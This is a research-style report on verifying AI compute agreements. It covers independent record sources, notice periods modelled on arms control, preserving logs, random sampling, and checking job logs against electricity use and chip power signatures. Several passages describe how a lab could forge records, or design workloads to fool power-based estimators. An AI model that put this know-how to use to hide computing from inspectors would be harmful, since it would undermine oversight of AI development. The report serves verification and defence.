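Wirecard, which processed card payments, claimed to work through three partner companies in countries where it had no license. The partners owed it commissions, by its account, and much of this money supposedly went into escrow accounts in Asia, where a trustee held it as security for the partners. Auditors from Ernst & Young (EY) could therefore compare Wirecard's books with papers from the partners and the trustee.

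According to Financial Times reporting summarized by Kahn (2020) in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, EY relied from 2016 to 2018 on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee as evidence of money at OCBC, a Singapore bank. OCBC later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY saw statements for the new accounts. The Philippine banks eventually told EY the statements were spurious.

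Wirecard's supervisory board had meanwhile hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate press allegations about the partner business. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the investigators could not obtain evidence from a source independent of Wirecard and its associates. For payments of about €1 billion into escrow, they had the trustee's confirmations but no bank statements. The trustee had ended its contract and no longer answered Wirecard's inquiries. The investigators checked another €85 million against bank statements, but these came from Wirecard Bank, a Wirecard subsidiary.

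The escrow deposits and the revenue from the partners appeared to support each other because they had risen broadly in step, but KPMG noted that both sets of figures came only from Wirecard's own accounting. KPMG's interim analysis of more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 also showed no material difference from the accounts, but Wirecard had supplied those records from a platform it ran itself.

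KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability or possible conflicts of interest. The trustee recommended its own successor, and nobody could show that Wirecard had vetted the successor either. The board resolution appointing the successor was dated February 2020, about three months after the change.

The investigators did have confirmations from the Philippine banks, addressed to EY. They wanted new confirmations directly from the banks' neutral offices, but the pandemic delayed them, so KPMG left the reliability of the existing ones open. It could not establish whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed. Within a week, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report* (2020) claimed that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the confirmations from partners and trustees among the documents the company had supplied.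 On 22 June Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company became insolvent the same month.

Requests for documents can also prompt new forgeries. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), police found evidence that Wirecard's former head of accounting had forged papers in early 2020 that went to KPMG and EY. The papers concerned a €50 million payment, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts, for which KPMG had asked to see the authorization. He denied involvement in the wider fraud. Inspectors should be especially careful with a document that turns up only after they ask for it. Wirecard, for instance, had told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of its meetings with partners in 2016 and 2017, but KPMG received such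 minutes from EY four days before it finished its report.

OCBC could have refuted the Singapore balances by answering one letter. EY argued that even the most robust audit might not uncover a fraud with accomplices in several institutions, which may be true of other frauds. A forger may also need to control only one employee at a source. Brian Fox, who founded a company that sells electronic bank confirmations, told Kahn that forgers often bribe or coerce a single bank employee, who is rarely the one authorized to confirm balances. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his point applies equally to a technician at a utility or a network carrier.

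### Links to check at an AI lab

An inspector should look for at least five links before treating two sources at a lab as separate.

- Shared owners. The lab may rent its building from a sister company or buy power from a plant with the same parent, and the landlord's meter readings are then little better than the lab's own. Company registers reveal many such ties. Contracts and payments may reveal others.
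- A cloud provider that is also an investor. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own stakes in it, and Microsoft has a similar double relationship with OpenAI. A minority stake doesn't let either side dictate the other's bills, but it gives the provider a reason to avoid embarrassing the lab. The bills are still useful, because a provider that removed usage from them would also have to explain the missing revenue in its own audited accounts.
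- One administrator account across several systems. If the same account can edit the job log, the chip telemetry and the backups, one person can change all three. The lab's access records should show this, unless that person controls them too.
- Records that staff or software copy from one another. A usage dashboard that takes its figures from the job log will always agree with it. Inspectors should ask where each figure was first recorded, and look for shared mistakes. If two records misspell the same machine name or lack the same hour, they probably have a common origin.
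- A state that controls both the lab and the utility. This is the hardest link to deal with, because the state may control most of the other sources in the country as well.

### When the state is the suspect

Under domestic law, the government usually wants to know what the lab did, so the lab has to deceive it without official help. Under a treaty, the government may itself be hiding the training run, and it can then order outside record keepers to cooperate and punish anyone who talks. Even private companies have little protection against orders issued in the name of national security. South Africa's main electricity utility, Eskom, belonged to the state, so its figures would have been a better check on the plant managers' honesty than on the government's.

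Domestic sources still have some value in this situation because each extra system needs its own false entries, and more people have to know about them, any of whom could make a mistake or defect. But one office can give every institution the same false figures, so the safest approach is to count all the domestic sources as a single source.

The remaining sources must be outside the state's control. A foreign chip maker knows what it shipped, and a foreign carrier can measure traffic at its own end of an international cable. Inspectors can also install their own instruments. Baker and colleagues propose instruments such as network taps vetted by both sides and sensors that send their readings to physically secured chips for analysis. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. They also list foreign intelligence, which a state may be able to gather without the suspect's consent,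 but warn that third parties find it harder to verify.

States can obstruct the use of these sources too. South Africa, otherwise very cooperative, kept the names of some foreign uranium suppliers secret and withheld the shipping documents, so inspectors could not check those imports with the sellers. They used sample analysis instead to look for signs that imported enriched uranium had gone through the plants. North Korea objected to the agency using any outside information. An AI agreement could prevent both disputes by requiring the names of foreign suppliers and stating that inspectors may act on information from other governments.

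### Counting sources that share a controller

Suppose an inspector has five sources, and each has a 30% chance of exposing a particular forgery. The 30% is an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real rate for AI labs. If the sources are independent, the forgery gets past each one with probability 0.7 and past all five with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%. The chance of exposing it is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

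Now suppose that the utility, the carrier and the bank are under common control, so that they all expose the forgery or all miss it. Together they count as one source, and the other two bring the total to three:

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

The inspector still has five sets of records, but the forger's chance of escaping has doubled, from 17% to 34%. The resulting 66% chance of detection may be too high, because it assumes that the three linked sources together still have a 30% chance of exposing the forgery. If their controller makes all three match the false job log, only the other two sources can expose it, and the chance of detection falls to 51%.

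Starting from 66%, a fourth record from the same controller would add nothing. Another independent source with a 30% chance would raise the total to 76%. Replacing one of the independent sources with a stronger one, such as a meter that the inspectors install and read themselves, might do more. If it had a 60% chance of exposing the forgery, the total would be

1 − 0.4 × 0.7^2 ≈ 80%.

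## Setting the notice period and preserving records on arrival

Even a lab that controls most of its own records needs time to make them agree. The notice period is the time between the lab learning of an inspection and the inspectors getting access to the records. It limits how many inconsistencies the lab can fix once it knows what inspectors want to see. Madoff's staff could prepare different records for different reviewers because they knew who was coming and what each had asked for.

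Inspectors can give notice of the visit, the site or the records they will read, and each helps a forger more than the last. A forger who knows only that inspectors will arrive this week has to falsify records at every site the lab owns. Once the site is known, the lab can put all its staff to work on that site's records. If the lab also knows that inspectors will read the telemetry of 40 particular servers on particular dates, the falsification may take an afternoon. Inspectors can therefore announce a visit fairly early, as long as they name the site late and name the records only after they have copied all the records there.

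### Notice in four arms control agreements

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wider inspection access in states that accept it.

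| Agreement | Notice of the visit | When inspectors name the site | Time from naming the site to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, short-notice inspections | 16 hours before arrival in the country | 4 to 24 hours after arrival | Up to about 10 hours |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival | Within 4 hours of arrival | Up to 24 hours to reach the site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Given together with the site | At least 12 hours before arrival | Up to 120 hours on the shortest notice |
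| Additional Protocol, any location | Given together with the site | At least 24 hours before access | At least 24 hours |
| Additional Protocol, certain inspections of declared facilities | Given together with the place | At least 2 hours before access | At least 2 hours, less in exceptional circumstances |

The INF Treaty had the strictest rules for the hours after inspectors named a site. Within one hour, the inspected side had to stop any missile, launcher or support equipment covered by the treaty from leaving the site, and within nine hours it had to deliver the inspectors there. The inspectors could then guard the exits and search vehicles. The freeze was evidently meant to stop anyone from removing a missile before the inspectors arrived. For visits to watch missiles being destroyed, the inspecting side had to give 72 hours' notice and name the site at the same time, since surprise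 would have added nothing. The treaty lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

New START, in force from February 2011 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017) to February 2026, allowed 24 hours for the journey, mainly so that bad weather would not make teams late. The treaty also guarded against emptied bases. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were present, inspectors could pick another site or go home without using up one of their yearly inspections. In some inspections, they waited until after the on-site briefing to name the item they wanted to examine. An AI agreement could borrow both rules. If a lab said that most of its logs were offline for maintenance, inspectors could go elsewhere without losing a visit.

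The chemical convention is the slowest of the four. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state learns the site at least 12 hours before the team lands and has up to 108 hours after the landing to grant access. The two sides may spend much of this time negotiating the perimeter and the protection of unrelated secrets. The state must start logging vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, so even on the shortest notice, traffic can go unrecorded for a full day after the state learns the location. Inspectors may not search people on their way out, and a person can carry a drive full of records in a pocket. The delay matters less for chemicals because they leave residues, and inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples at the perimeter while they wait. No state had requested such an inspection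 by 2020, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called doing so uncharted territory.

The Additional Protocol came out of the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*). The IAEA's board approved it in May 1997, and the IAEA describes its main aim as providing assurance about both declared and undeclared activities. The intervals in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The two-hour rule is presumably meant to stop a state from clearing out one building while inspectors are in another. The IAEA notifies the government, but in the United States the government must then notify the site's occupant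 in writing as soon as possible, so a company may also get most of the 24 hours.

These intervals suit missiles, which take hours to move, and chemicals, which take days to clean up, but an administrator can change a log in minutes. For computing records, the freeze should start when inspectors name the site, which under domestic law they could do on arrival.

### What delay allowed in Iraq and Iran

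After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons program and open its sites to inspectors. On 23 June 1991 an IAEA team asked to enter part of an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, where it expected to find equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq refused for three days, and the equipment was gone when the team got in. On 28 June guards kept the team out of another military site, near Fallujah, while a convoy of trucks drove away. Soldiers fired into the air to keep the inspectors back, but the inspectors still photographed the loads, which included parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been running several secret enrichment programs.

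The standoff in September was about documents. On 23 September, in a Baghdad building, inspectors found papers on the weapons program. Iraqi officials took them away and returned them hours later, apparently with some missing. The next day the team found more papers in another building and would not give them up, so Iraq stopped the team from leaving. The inspectors spent four days in the car park before Iraq gave way under pressure from the Security Council. The papers showed that Iraq had been designing an implosion bomb, but inspectors needed other sources, including suppliers' records of Iraq's imports, to learn the rest. David Kay, who led the team, later told the US Senate that Iraq had been 12 to 18 months from having enough material for a weapon. Estimates before the war had been four or five years.

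Iran's delays lasted much longer. In early 2003 the IAEA asked to see the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Iran let inspectors into parts of it in March but did not let them take samples until August, after it had substantially renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there. By September 2005 the IAEA was telling its board that it needed more than the protocol gave it, including access to people and purchasing documents.

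Iran obstructed inspectors more effectively at Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected it had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. The agency asked to visit one building in early 2012. Satellite images then showed demolition and earth-moving around it, and Iran didn't grant access until September 2015, when Iranian staff took the samples under IAEA monitoring. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to be conclusive, and the agency concluded that Iran's work on the site had seriously weakened its ability to verify what had happened there. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites for over half a year, but samples from both still contained uranium particles.

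Inspectors could still find evidence at Kalaye after a delay because uranium dust is hard to remove completely. An overwritten log entry may leave no comparable trace on the same system, so a similar delay could leave an AI inspector with no record at all. The dispute in the car park would also have mattered less if the team had already sent copies out of the country. Copying every record at a data center may take days, but an inspector can read a 64-character hash of them over the phone. The lab could still seize the copies after that, but it could not replace them with altered ones without someone noticing.

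### What to copy first

Forensic examiners collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published such an order in 2002, from a machine's memory to its archived copies. A similar order for a cluster might look like this, although each site sets its own retention times.

| Order | Record | How it disappears |
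|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scheduler's live list of jobs | Slurm drops a finished job from memory after five minutes by default, though it can keep a permanent entry in a database |
| 2 | Traffic and error counters on network switches and chips | Many reset when the equipment restarts |
| 3 | Detailed chip telemetry | Prometheus, a common monitoring program, keeps 15 days by default |
| 4 | Each server's own system log | Many Linux systems keep about four weeks |
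| 5 | Job log database, request log, access records | Usually last for months or years, but administrators can edit them |
| 6 | Backups, checkpoints and drive counters | Slow to copy, but a deletion schedule may be running |

Deletion schedules need attention at the start, because they destroy evidence even if nobody at the lab does anything wrong. If the example site keeps detailed telemetry for 15 days, a five-day wait like the one the chemical convention allows would lose a third of it.

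Most of the urgent records are small. If each of the 10,000 accelerators reports its load, temperature and power draw every 10 seconds, together they produce about 260 million readings a day, or 3.9 billion over 15 days. At roughly two bytes each after compression, those readings take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A lab would struggle to argue that copying them takes days.

The copying itself has five steps:

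1. The lab's administrators suspend automatic deletion, remote access and every account that can edit the records, while inspectors watch. They keep one or two supervised accounts so that they can fix breakdowns.
2. The inspectors note how far each system's clock is from a reference clock they brought with them.
3. They copy each record from the system that first stored it, with their own read-only software.
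4. They compute a hash of each copy, and both sides sign the list. INF inspectors and their escorts signed each measurement together in the same way, and each side kept a print of every photograph.
5. They send the signed list out of the building, and check it against any hashes the lab deposited in advance.

The first step, blocking access to accounts, is easy to get wrong. In November 2009, European Commission officials investigating a Czech energy company for possible collusion told it to block several managers' email accounts. The next day they found that someone had changed the password on one account so its owner could use it again, and they later learned that the IT department had diverted messages from others. The Commission fined the company €2.5 million in 2012. Inspectors should test each block themselves and test it again the next morning.

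Outside record keepers need a message at the same hour, preferably a few minutes before the team reaches the door. Companies that store the lab's backups or monitoring data are the most urgent, because the lab may be able to delete those records remotely. Cloud providers, the network carrier and the utility come next. The message only needs to ask them to keep what they have, and the inspectors can request the contents later. American law already separates these steps. A government agency can require a communications or cloud company to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks a court order to see them.

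### Drawing machines and dates at random

The inspectors can't study everything they copy, so they need a sample that the lab could not predict. The example site has 1,250 servers, or 112,500 server-days over 90 days. To choose the sample, the inspectors and the lab each write down a long random number and exchange hashes of the two numbers, which commits each side to its number. They then reveal the numbers, and a published program uses both to pick the server-days, so neither side can steer the result. The draw has to come after the copying, or the lab could alter the records for the chosen days before the inspectors copied them.

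The hidden run used 250 of the servers for 45 of the 90 days, so a random server-day has a 10% chance of falling inside it. The chance that *n* draws all miss is 0.9^n, and 44 draws bring it below 1%. But landing on the hidden run exposes it only if something in that day's records contradicts the job log. If each such day has a 30% chance of revealing a contradiction, each draw has a 3% chance of success, and the inspectors need 152 draws to get the same assurance:

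0.97^152 ≈ 1%.

The 30% is invented, and the calculation treats every server-day as an independent chance of detection. If the lab skillfully used one program to edit the records on all 250 servers, every draw may miss the edits. The sample should therefore cover several kinds of record, such as telemetry, switch counters and the servers' own logs, and not just more days of the same kind.

### Objections to short notice

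Short notice does little against a lab that has falsified its records from the start, because that lab has nothing to change before inspectors arrive. Only comparisons with outside records and the difficulty of keeping up a false account for years are likely to expose it. Short notice does take away the easier option of keeping an accurate log and altering it before each visit. Random selection also prevents a lab from forging only the records it expects inspectors to read.

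A freeze on deletion could fill the shared storage, because training runs normally discard old checkpoints as they write new ones, and a full disk can crash unrelated runs. Many storage systems can take a snapshot, which preserves the files almost instantly so that inspectors can copy them later. Inspectors could also let the lab delete old checkpoints after recording the hash and size of each, though the contents would be lost. If inspectors need to stop the whole example site, an hour's stop would use up 10,000 accelerator-hours, or about 0.05% of the site's capacity over the inspection period, so a short stop would disrupt little work.

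Trade secrets are the harder problem. An article in War on the Rocks about monitoring AI training in the United States and China lists what an inspector might learn from the records, such as how fast a state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading lab organizes training. Even a series of totals could reveal the rhythm of a lab's experiments. In 1963, according to the article, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, but the Soviet Union offered only three, partly because inspections also created openings for espionage. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

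The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the accusation. An AI agreement can't copy that rule because inspectors would need to examine the computers.

A better answer is to seal the records before anyone reads them. The inspectors encrypt their copies on the spot, with a separate key for each server-day, and split every key so that opening a file requires both sides. The copies go into a locked room that neither side can enter alone, as the INF Treaty required for inspectors' stored equipment. After the draw, the two sides open only the chosen server-days, which is about 0.14% of the total with 152 draws. For comparisons that need a figure from the whole log, such as its total accelerator-hours, a computer inside the room could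 process the files and release only that figure.

Even with sealing, inspectors have to open a few files at random before they leave, to check that the copies are readable. The lab also has to trust that nobody will break the encryption later, and the War on the Rocks article warns that future AI systems may draw more from stored data than anyone can today. The agreement should therefore set a date for destroying all copies except those of records under dispute. The article proposes that the inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, but calls it conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Two friendly governments could test the sealing procedure at an ordinary data center now, before any treaty depends on it.

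## Comparing job logs with electricity use

Electricity is a good first check on the copied job log, because every busy accelerator uses it and the utility measures it without the lab's help. Inspectors estimate how much computing the site's electricity could have powered, subtract the computing recorded in the log, and examine the remainder. Scher and Thiergart describe the goal of this kind of compute accounting as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

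### From a meter reading to accelerator-hours

A kilowatt (kW) measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy it uses in an hour at that rate. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours. To turn a site's energy use into computing, inspectors need six steps:

1. Get the energy delivered during the inspection period from the utility, and add any that came from generators, batteries or solar panels on the site.
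2. Subtract what the site used for other things, such as offices, storage and ordinary servers.
3. Subtract cooling and the losses in power equipment. Cooling depends on the weather as well as on the computing, so a hot month needs a larger allowance.
4. Subtract what the accelerators would have used if they had all been switched on but idle.
5. Divide the rest by the extra power that an accelerator draws when it is busy. The result is in accelerator-hours.
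6. Compare that result with the hours in the job log.

Two figures are enough for steps 2 to 4 at the example site. A busy accelerator draws 1.4 kW and an idle one draws 0.3 kW. Both figures include the accelerator's share of the power used by the server, network and cooling. Nvidia rates an H100 at 0.7 kW, so the chip accounts for about half of the 1.4 kW.

The job log lists 12.96 million busy accelerator-hours and leaves 8.64 million idle. If it is accurate, the site should have used

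12.96 million hours × 1.4 kW + 8.64 million hours × 0.3 kW ≈ 20.7 GWh.

The hidden run kept 2,000 supposedly idle accelerators busy for 2.16 million hours, and each drew 1.1 kW more than an idle one would have:

2.16 million hours × 1.1 kW ≈ 2.4 GWh.

The utility's meter therefore shows 23.1 GWh, about 11% more than the log can explain. Working backwards, 10,000 idle accelerators would have used 6.5 GWh over the 90 days, so the site's busy hours come to

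(23.1 GWh − 6.5 GWh) ÷ 1.1 kW ≈ 15.1 million accelerator-hours,

which is 2.16 million more than the log lists.

### How large an error the comparison can stand

In practice the gap would be less clear, because the 1.4 kW for busy accelerators and 0.3 kW for idle ones are estimates. If busy accelerators drew 1.5 kW, an honest site would use 1.3 GWh more than expected over the period. That is over half of what the hidden run used, and much more than the roughly 0.1 GWh error of a meter accurate to half a percent. Idle power varies too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020, at 63 to 96 watts, depending partly on whether it had just finished heavy work.

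Suppose the prediction of 20.7 GWh has a standard error of 5%, or about 1 GWh. The hidden run's 2.4 GWh is about 2.3 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest site would show an excess that large about once in 90 inspections. With a standard error of 10%, the same 2.4 GWh is only about 1.1 standard errors, and roughly one honest site in eight would show as much, so the excess would justify questioning the lab but hardly accusing it of falsifying records.

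A 5% error in predicted energy use is plausible for a site whose work the inspectors understand well. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a model that learns from measured power traces and predicts the power used for inference, from single servers up to whole facilities. For most configurations tested, the model's median error in total energy was below 5%. A lab that runs thousands of small experiments alongside its inference would probably be harder to predict.

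The 90-day total is also the least informative way to use the meter data. The hidden run lasted 45 days and added 2.2 megawatts to the 9.6 megawatts that the log implies. Over those 45 days alone, the excess is 23%, or about 4.6 standard errors for a model with a 5% standard error. An inspector who plots the 15-minute readings against the load predicted from the log would see a gap open on the day the run started and close on the day it stopped. Many modeling errors, such as a wrong figure for idle power, stay roughly constant and would not produce those two steps. But inspectors who search every possible stretch of days will sometimes find an excess by chance, so they need a stricter threshold. If a hidden run covers the whole inspection period, they will see the steps only if the utility also supplies readings from the months before and after.

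Inspectors can reduce the error by calibrating the model at the site. They could ask the lab to run a known job on 1,000 idle accelerators for an hour and check that the load rises by about 1.1 megawatts. The inspectors should choose the job, because a lab could pick one that uses an unusual amount of power and so make its ordinary work seem to use more energy than it does.

### Which meter to read

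Electricity passes several meters on its way to a chip. The intervals and errors below are typical, though equipment varies.

| Meter | Interval | Who owns it | Error and what adds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Often 15 minutes | Utility | Under 1%, but the reading includes cooling, offices and everything else on the site |
| Substation or building meter | Seconds to minutes | Utility, landlord or lab | About 1%, and usually still includes cooling |
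| Rack or server meter | Seconds to minutes | Landlord or lab | One to a few percent, plus the servers' fans and ordinary processors |
| Sensor on the chip | About a tenth of a second | Lab, whose software reads it | Perhaps 5%, and the lab can falsify the reading |
| Clamp around a chip's power cable | Microseconds | Inspectors | Measures current rather than power, and each chip needs its own clamp |

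Inspectors who read a meter closer to the chips have less electricity used by other equipment to subtract, but they usually have to trust the lab more. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, while measuring each chip's power precisely may require redesigning the servers. They suggest metering the unit that distributes power to each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

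The example site's hidden run is obvious at the server level. A server with eight idle accelerators draws about 2.4 kW and a busy one about 11.2 kW, or slightly less if the cooling runs on another circuit. The job log lists 250 servers as idle for 45 days, but their meters would show nearly five times the idle power draw. Even a 50% error would not make a busy server look idle.

If the lab owns the server meters, it can replace their readings with ones typical of idle servers. The servers' total would then fall short of the utility's figure by the energy the hidden run used. The inspectors would again have to rely on the 11% excess, with its uncertainty, but they would now have two sets of records to question. If they had installed the server meters themselves, they would need the site total only as a check.

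Bills are less useful than any of these readings. Garanin, an energy executive, complains in Utility Dive that grid operators often settle accounts 30 days after an event, though data centers already record their power and cooling in detail. He wants that data to be timestamped, tamper-evident and verifiable by third parties in real time, so that grid companies can check whether data centers reduce load as promised. If regulators adopt anything like this for the grid, AI inspectors could use the same records.

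### RAND's three options

The comparison so far uses the declared hours in the job log, which is the record under suspicion. In RAND's scheme, inspectors instead start from declared work they have checked separately, for instance by re-running parts of it, and ask how much of the site's computing that work accounts for. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

All three have to account for utilization, the share of an accelerator's theoretical peak speed that a program achieves. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the program, the hardware and the engineers' skill. Utilization is different from the share of time that accelerators are busy, which is 60% at the example site. A chip that spends most of a job waiting for data from memory is logged as busy but does very little arithmetic.

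#### Assume that the lab worked efficiently

In option A, inspectors count the hours when accelerators were active, using electricity meters or another method. They then calculate how many of those hours the declared work needed if the lab ran it efficiently:

accelerator-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization).

Suppose the lab declares a training run of 3.6×10^24 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run needs 2 million accelerator-hours at 50% utilization and 2.5 million at 40%. If inspectors assume 40% and the lab secretly achieves 50%, it gains half a million hours for undeclared work. Inspectors should therefore assume a high figure, but if they assume 50% and an honest lab achieves only 40%, half a million hours of its legitimate work will appear unexplained.

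Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar jobs have achieved, and perhaps giving inefficient labs technical help. They say large training runs commonly reach about 50%. Automated research consists largely of small experiments, which often do much worse, so this option may leave the most unexplained hours at the sites most relevant to a rule on automated research.

#### Estimate operations from measurements

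In option B, inspectors estimate the number of operations the chips performed from the energy they used:

total operations = power × operations per joule, added up over the whole period.

A joule is one watt for one second. The declared work then explains

declared operations × (operations performed ÷ operations needed).

Training programs often calculate some results twice because this can be faster than storing and retrieving them, and the ratio accounts for this repetition. Inspectors would assume a low ratio so that the lab can't pass off hidden work as repetition. The strictest choice is 1, which allows no repetition and would make training noticeably less efficient. Inference normally has a ratio of 1. Inspectors can combine options A and B for inference, but for training the options' cautious assumptions conflict, because A assumes the most efficient training and B assumes training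 without repetition, a common way to make it more efficient.

Option B's weakness is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the kind of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a power meter can show. Kimpson and colleagues' paper, whose second author also led the RAND paper, measured this on A100s and found a 25-fold difference between the operations that used the least and the most energy. They then asked how much hidden computing a power meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the most computing the machine could do in the declared number format. They assumed a perfect meter and a verified declaration, which favors the method.

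The estimated limit on hidden work is between 0.41 and 1.16 of a machine's capacity. The lower figure comes from an experiment with pairs of runs that used the same energy, in which one run did up to that much additional, hidden work. The upper figure comes from a worst-case calculation, and real programs may not be able to reach it. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

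Extra checks would lower the upper figure. It would fall to 0.34 if inspectors could re-run the declared work on their own hardware and also knew the speed at which the lab had run its chips. Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody can yet observe this speed reliably from outside, and without it the figure stays around 1. The figure reaches 0.059 only when inspectors have every extra check and can also assume that the hidden work resembles two programs the researchers measured.

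The example site's hidden run comes to about 0.04 on the same scale, because it used 10% of the site's accelerator-hours at 40% of peak speed. Even in the best case, the calculation might therefore not rule it out, though it is still unclear how to extend the calculation from one chip to a whole site. This doesn't contradict the figure of 2.3 standard errors above, which depends on the assumption that the lab's declared work used a normal amount of energy, and a lab that expected the check could try to make that assumption false.

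#### Testing the estimate on two old chips

An experiment in 2026 tried to count training operations from outside in this way, on two linked Nvidia V100s, an accelerator from 2017. The researcher's estimator used three signals: each chip's power, how busy its memory was, and the traffic between the two chips. In outline, the estimate was

operations ≈ (energy above idle − fixed overhead − energy for moving data) ÷ energy per operation.

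The researcher ran 88 versions of a small training program, varying the model's size and shape, the batch size and other settings. The researcher used a random two thirds of the versions to set the constants in the formula and tested it on the rest, repeating this 200 times.

The formula had a median error of 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. The power-only result is encouraging for inspectors, because power is much easier to measure from outside than traffic between chips. A small neural network that used all three signals did best, with a median error of 10.4%, but half of its estimates were still off by more than that.

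The researcher then ran programs designed to mislead the estimator. The most effective raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single case was a 41% undercount. An undercount that large would make a run of 1.6×10^25 operations appear to fall below the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. The neural network was the most accurate on ordinary programs but also the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it, so a separate team with more time might have done better or worse.

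A test on two old chips can show that power use closely follows the amount of training when the programs resemble those used for calibration, but not how accurate the method would be at a data center. Every version of the test kept both chips at least 80% busy with training on random data, while a real site mixes training, inference, failed jobs and idle time across thousands of chips. The power readings also came from the chips' own sensors, through software that a lab would control. An outside meter's readings would include cooling and other equipment, which would add error. Errors on individual jobs would partly cancel over a large site, but an error in the energy per operation would affect every job in the same direction.

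#### Match each workload's physical signature

In option C, inspectors count active accelerator-hours as in option A, but accept an hour as explained only if its power pattern, or another physical trace, fits the work the lab declared for it. They learn the expected patterns by running the declared programs on their own similar hardware. Baker and colleagues mainly worry that a lab could produce the expected pattern while doing other work.

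In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson tested a version of this comparison on one H200, an Nvidia accelerator from 2024. He clamped a probe around the chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model only to the declared activities, inference and idling, so that it would flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds.

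The model raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, the example site's 10,000 accelerators would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Inspectors could count only alarms that occur on many neighboring chips at once, since a large training run needs all of them at the same time. Someone would still have to show that this works on more than one chip.

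The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the idle time, so inspectors would notice the mistake at once. If the recording included training that did not belong there, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work. Inspectors can check for this by deliberately running training to see whether the monitor flags it, but Kimpson found that this test does not catch every corrupted recording. Inspectors should therefore control what runs on the chips while they make the recording. Kimpson did not test the monitor against a lab that changed its methods in response to it.

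### Recognizing programs by their power use

Researchers were identifying programs by their power use well before anyone proposed doing so for AI agreements. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) aimed to help administrators find people misusing scientific computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers put one meter on a production rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and trained a system to recognize the power patterns of 12 scientific programs. At best, 97% of the system's identifications were correct, and it found 95% of the occasions when a program was running. It did less well when several programs shared the rack. The servers used ordinary processors rather than accelerators, and nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

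Later work moved to accelerators. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released data on 3,430 labeled jobs from a working cluster, including each chip's power use, so that researchers could compete to identify the jobs. *Minos* (2026) sorts jobs on shared clusters by the size and frequency of their power spikes, to manage power better. Neither is about catching dishonest operators, but inspectors could build on both.

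Researchers have since tested whether training can be recognized when someone tries to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and other sensor readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised programs, which were of kinds it had not been trained on. A classifier trained on one type of data center chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another, which matters because inspectors may not own the same chips as the lab. The results assume that the lab can't alter the sensor readings, which today's chips don't guarantee.

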